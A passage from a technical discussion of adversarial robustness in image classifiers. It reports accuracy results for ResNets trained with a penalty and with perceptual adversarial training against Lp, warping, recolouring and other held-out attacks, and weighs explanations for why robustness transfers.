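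With L2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under StAdv from 0.8% to 34.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. It also raised accuracy under two attacks that Kang and colleagues had designed, from 13.5% to 25.7% under Elastic and from 6.4% to 21.8% under a version of JPEG with an L1 limit. With L∞ training, clean accuracy fell further, by about 10 points. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no errors that the other parts had missed.

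A defender who knows the attacks can still do better. Training the same ResNet-18 directly on L∞, L2, StAdv and a recolouring attack gave 27.2% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the four, compared with 11.3% for L2 training with the penalty.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains against a stronger attack. In its fast version, the attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the LPIPS limit. The penalty grows with every step, but the attack doesn't force altered images back within the limit. Dai and colleagues note that this attack was stronger than every other attack in PAT's original tests and covers a large part of them. If the set of distortions used in training, S, contains the set used in testing, T, the worst-case loss under T cannot exceed the worst-case loss under S. Some of PAT's apparent transfer to unseen distortions therefore comes from training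 on a set that already includes them.

The penalty and the size of the perceptual limit partly substitute for each other. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 without the penalty and with λ = 0.1. In the last row, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks on it.

| Test | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.5, penalty | Limit 1 | Limit 1, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
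| Clean | 86.6 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| L∞ | 38.8 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| L2 | 44.3 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 35.1 |
| Warping | 5.8 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| Recolouring | 60.8 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| All four | 2.1 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.8 |

With the penalty, the network trained at the smaller limit came within 3 points of the accuracy of the one trained at the larger limit against all four attacks, and was 13.5 points more accurate on clean pictures. It lost 7 points of accuracy under both Lp attacks. Half as much penalty gave only 3.7% accuracy against all four attacks. Such an abrupt improvement is odd, and these runs need repeating with other random seeds.

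In the tests of Kaufmann and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, the penalty had added only about 3 points to PAT's UA2.

### Applying the explanations to the held-out attacks

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from random corruptions, Lp attacks and warping. The eight core attacks of 2023 are a harder test because adversarial training affected them unevenly. It helped a ResNet-50 a great deal on Snow but hardly at all on Gabor and Kaleidoscope.

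Similarity to Lp-bounded changes explains the two extreme results. JPEG is the closest of the eight distortions to an Lp-bounded change, and the L2 network gained most on it. Kaleidoscope polygons resemble no small pixel change, and neither Lp-trained network coped with them. Both results could have been predicted, and Kang and colleagues had already found in 2019 that robustness to different Lp attacks is correlated. But similarity doesn't explain why robustness carried over to Snow and Glitch, since snowflakes and shifted colour channels don't look like small pixel changes either. Nor does it explain why the L∞-trained ResNet-50 did much worse on JPEG than the L2 network.

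If frequency explains the differences, adversarial training should help against Gabor noise, because the noise's fine stripes have much of their energy in the high frequencies, where adversarially trained networks are steadier. But these networks hardly gained on it. The stripes may be too coarse to count as high-frequency, or so strong that training within the perturbation limit offers no protection. Calculating the share of high-frequency energy in each of the eight distortions would show whether that share is related to the gains from adversarial training.

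Of the four explanations, only similarity and frequency give each distortion a number that doesn't depend on how the defended network performs. Only similarity has correctly ranked hundreds of training recipes on most corruptions, and neither has done so on optimised distortions. Variation also gives each attack a number, but calculating it requires the attack, which the defender could use to measure accuracy directly. Flat minima give no number for individual distortions, so the theory can account for differences between distortions only after the results are known.
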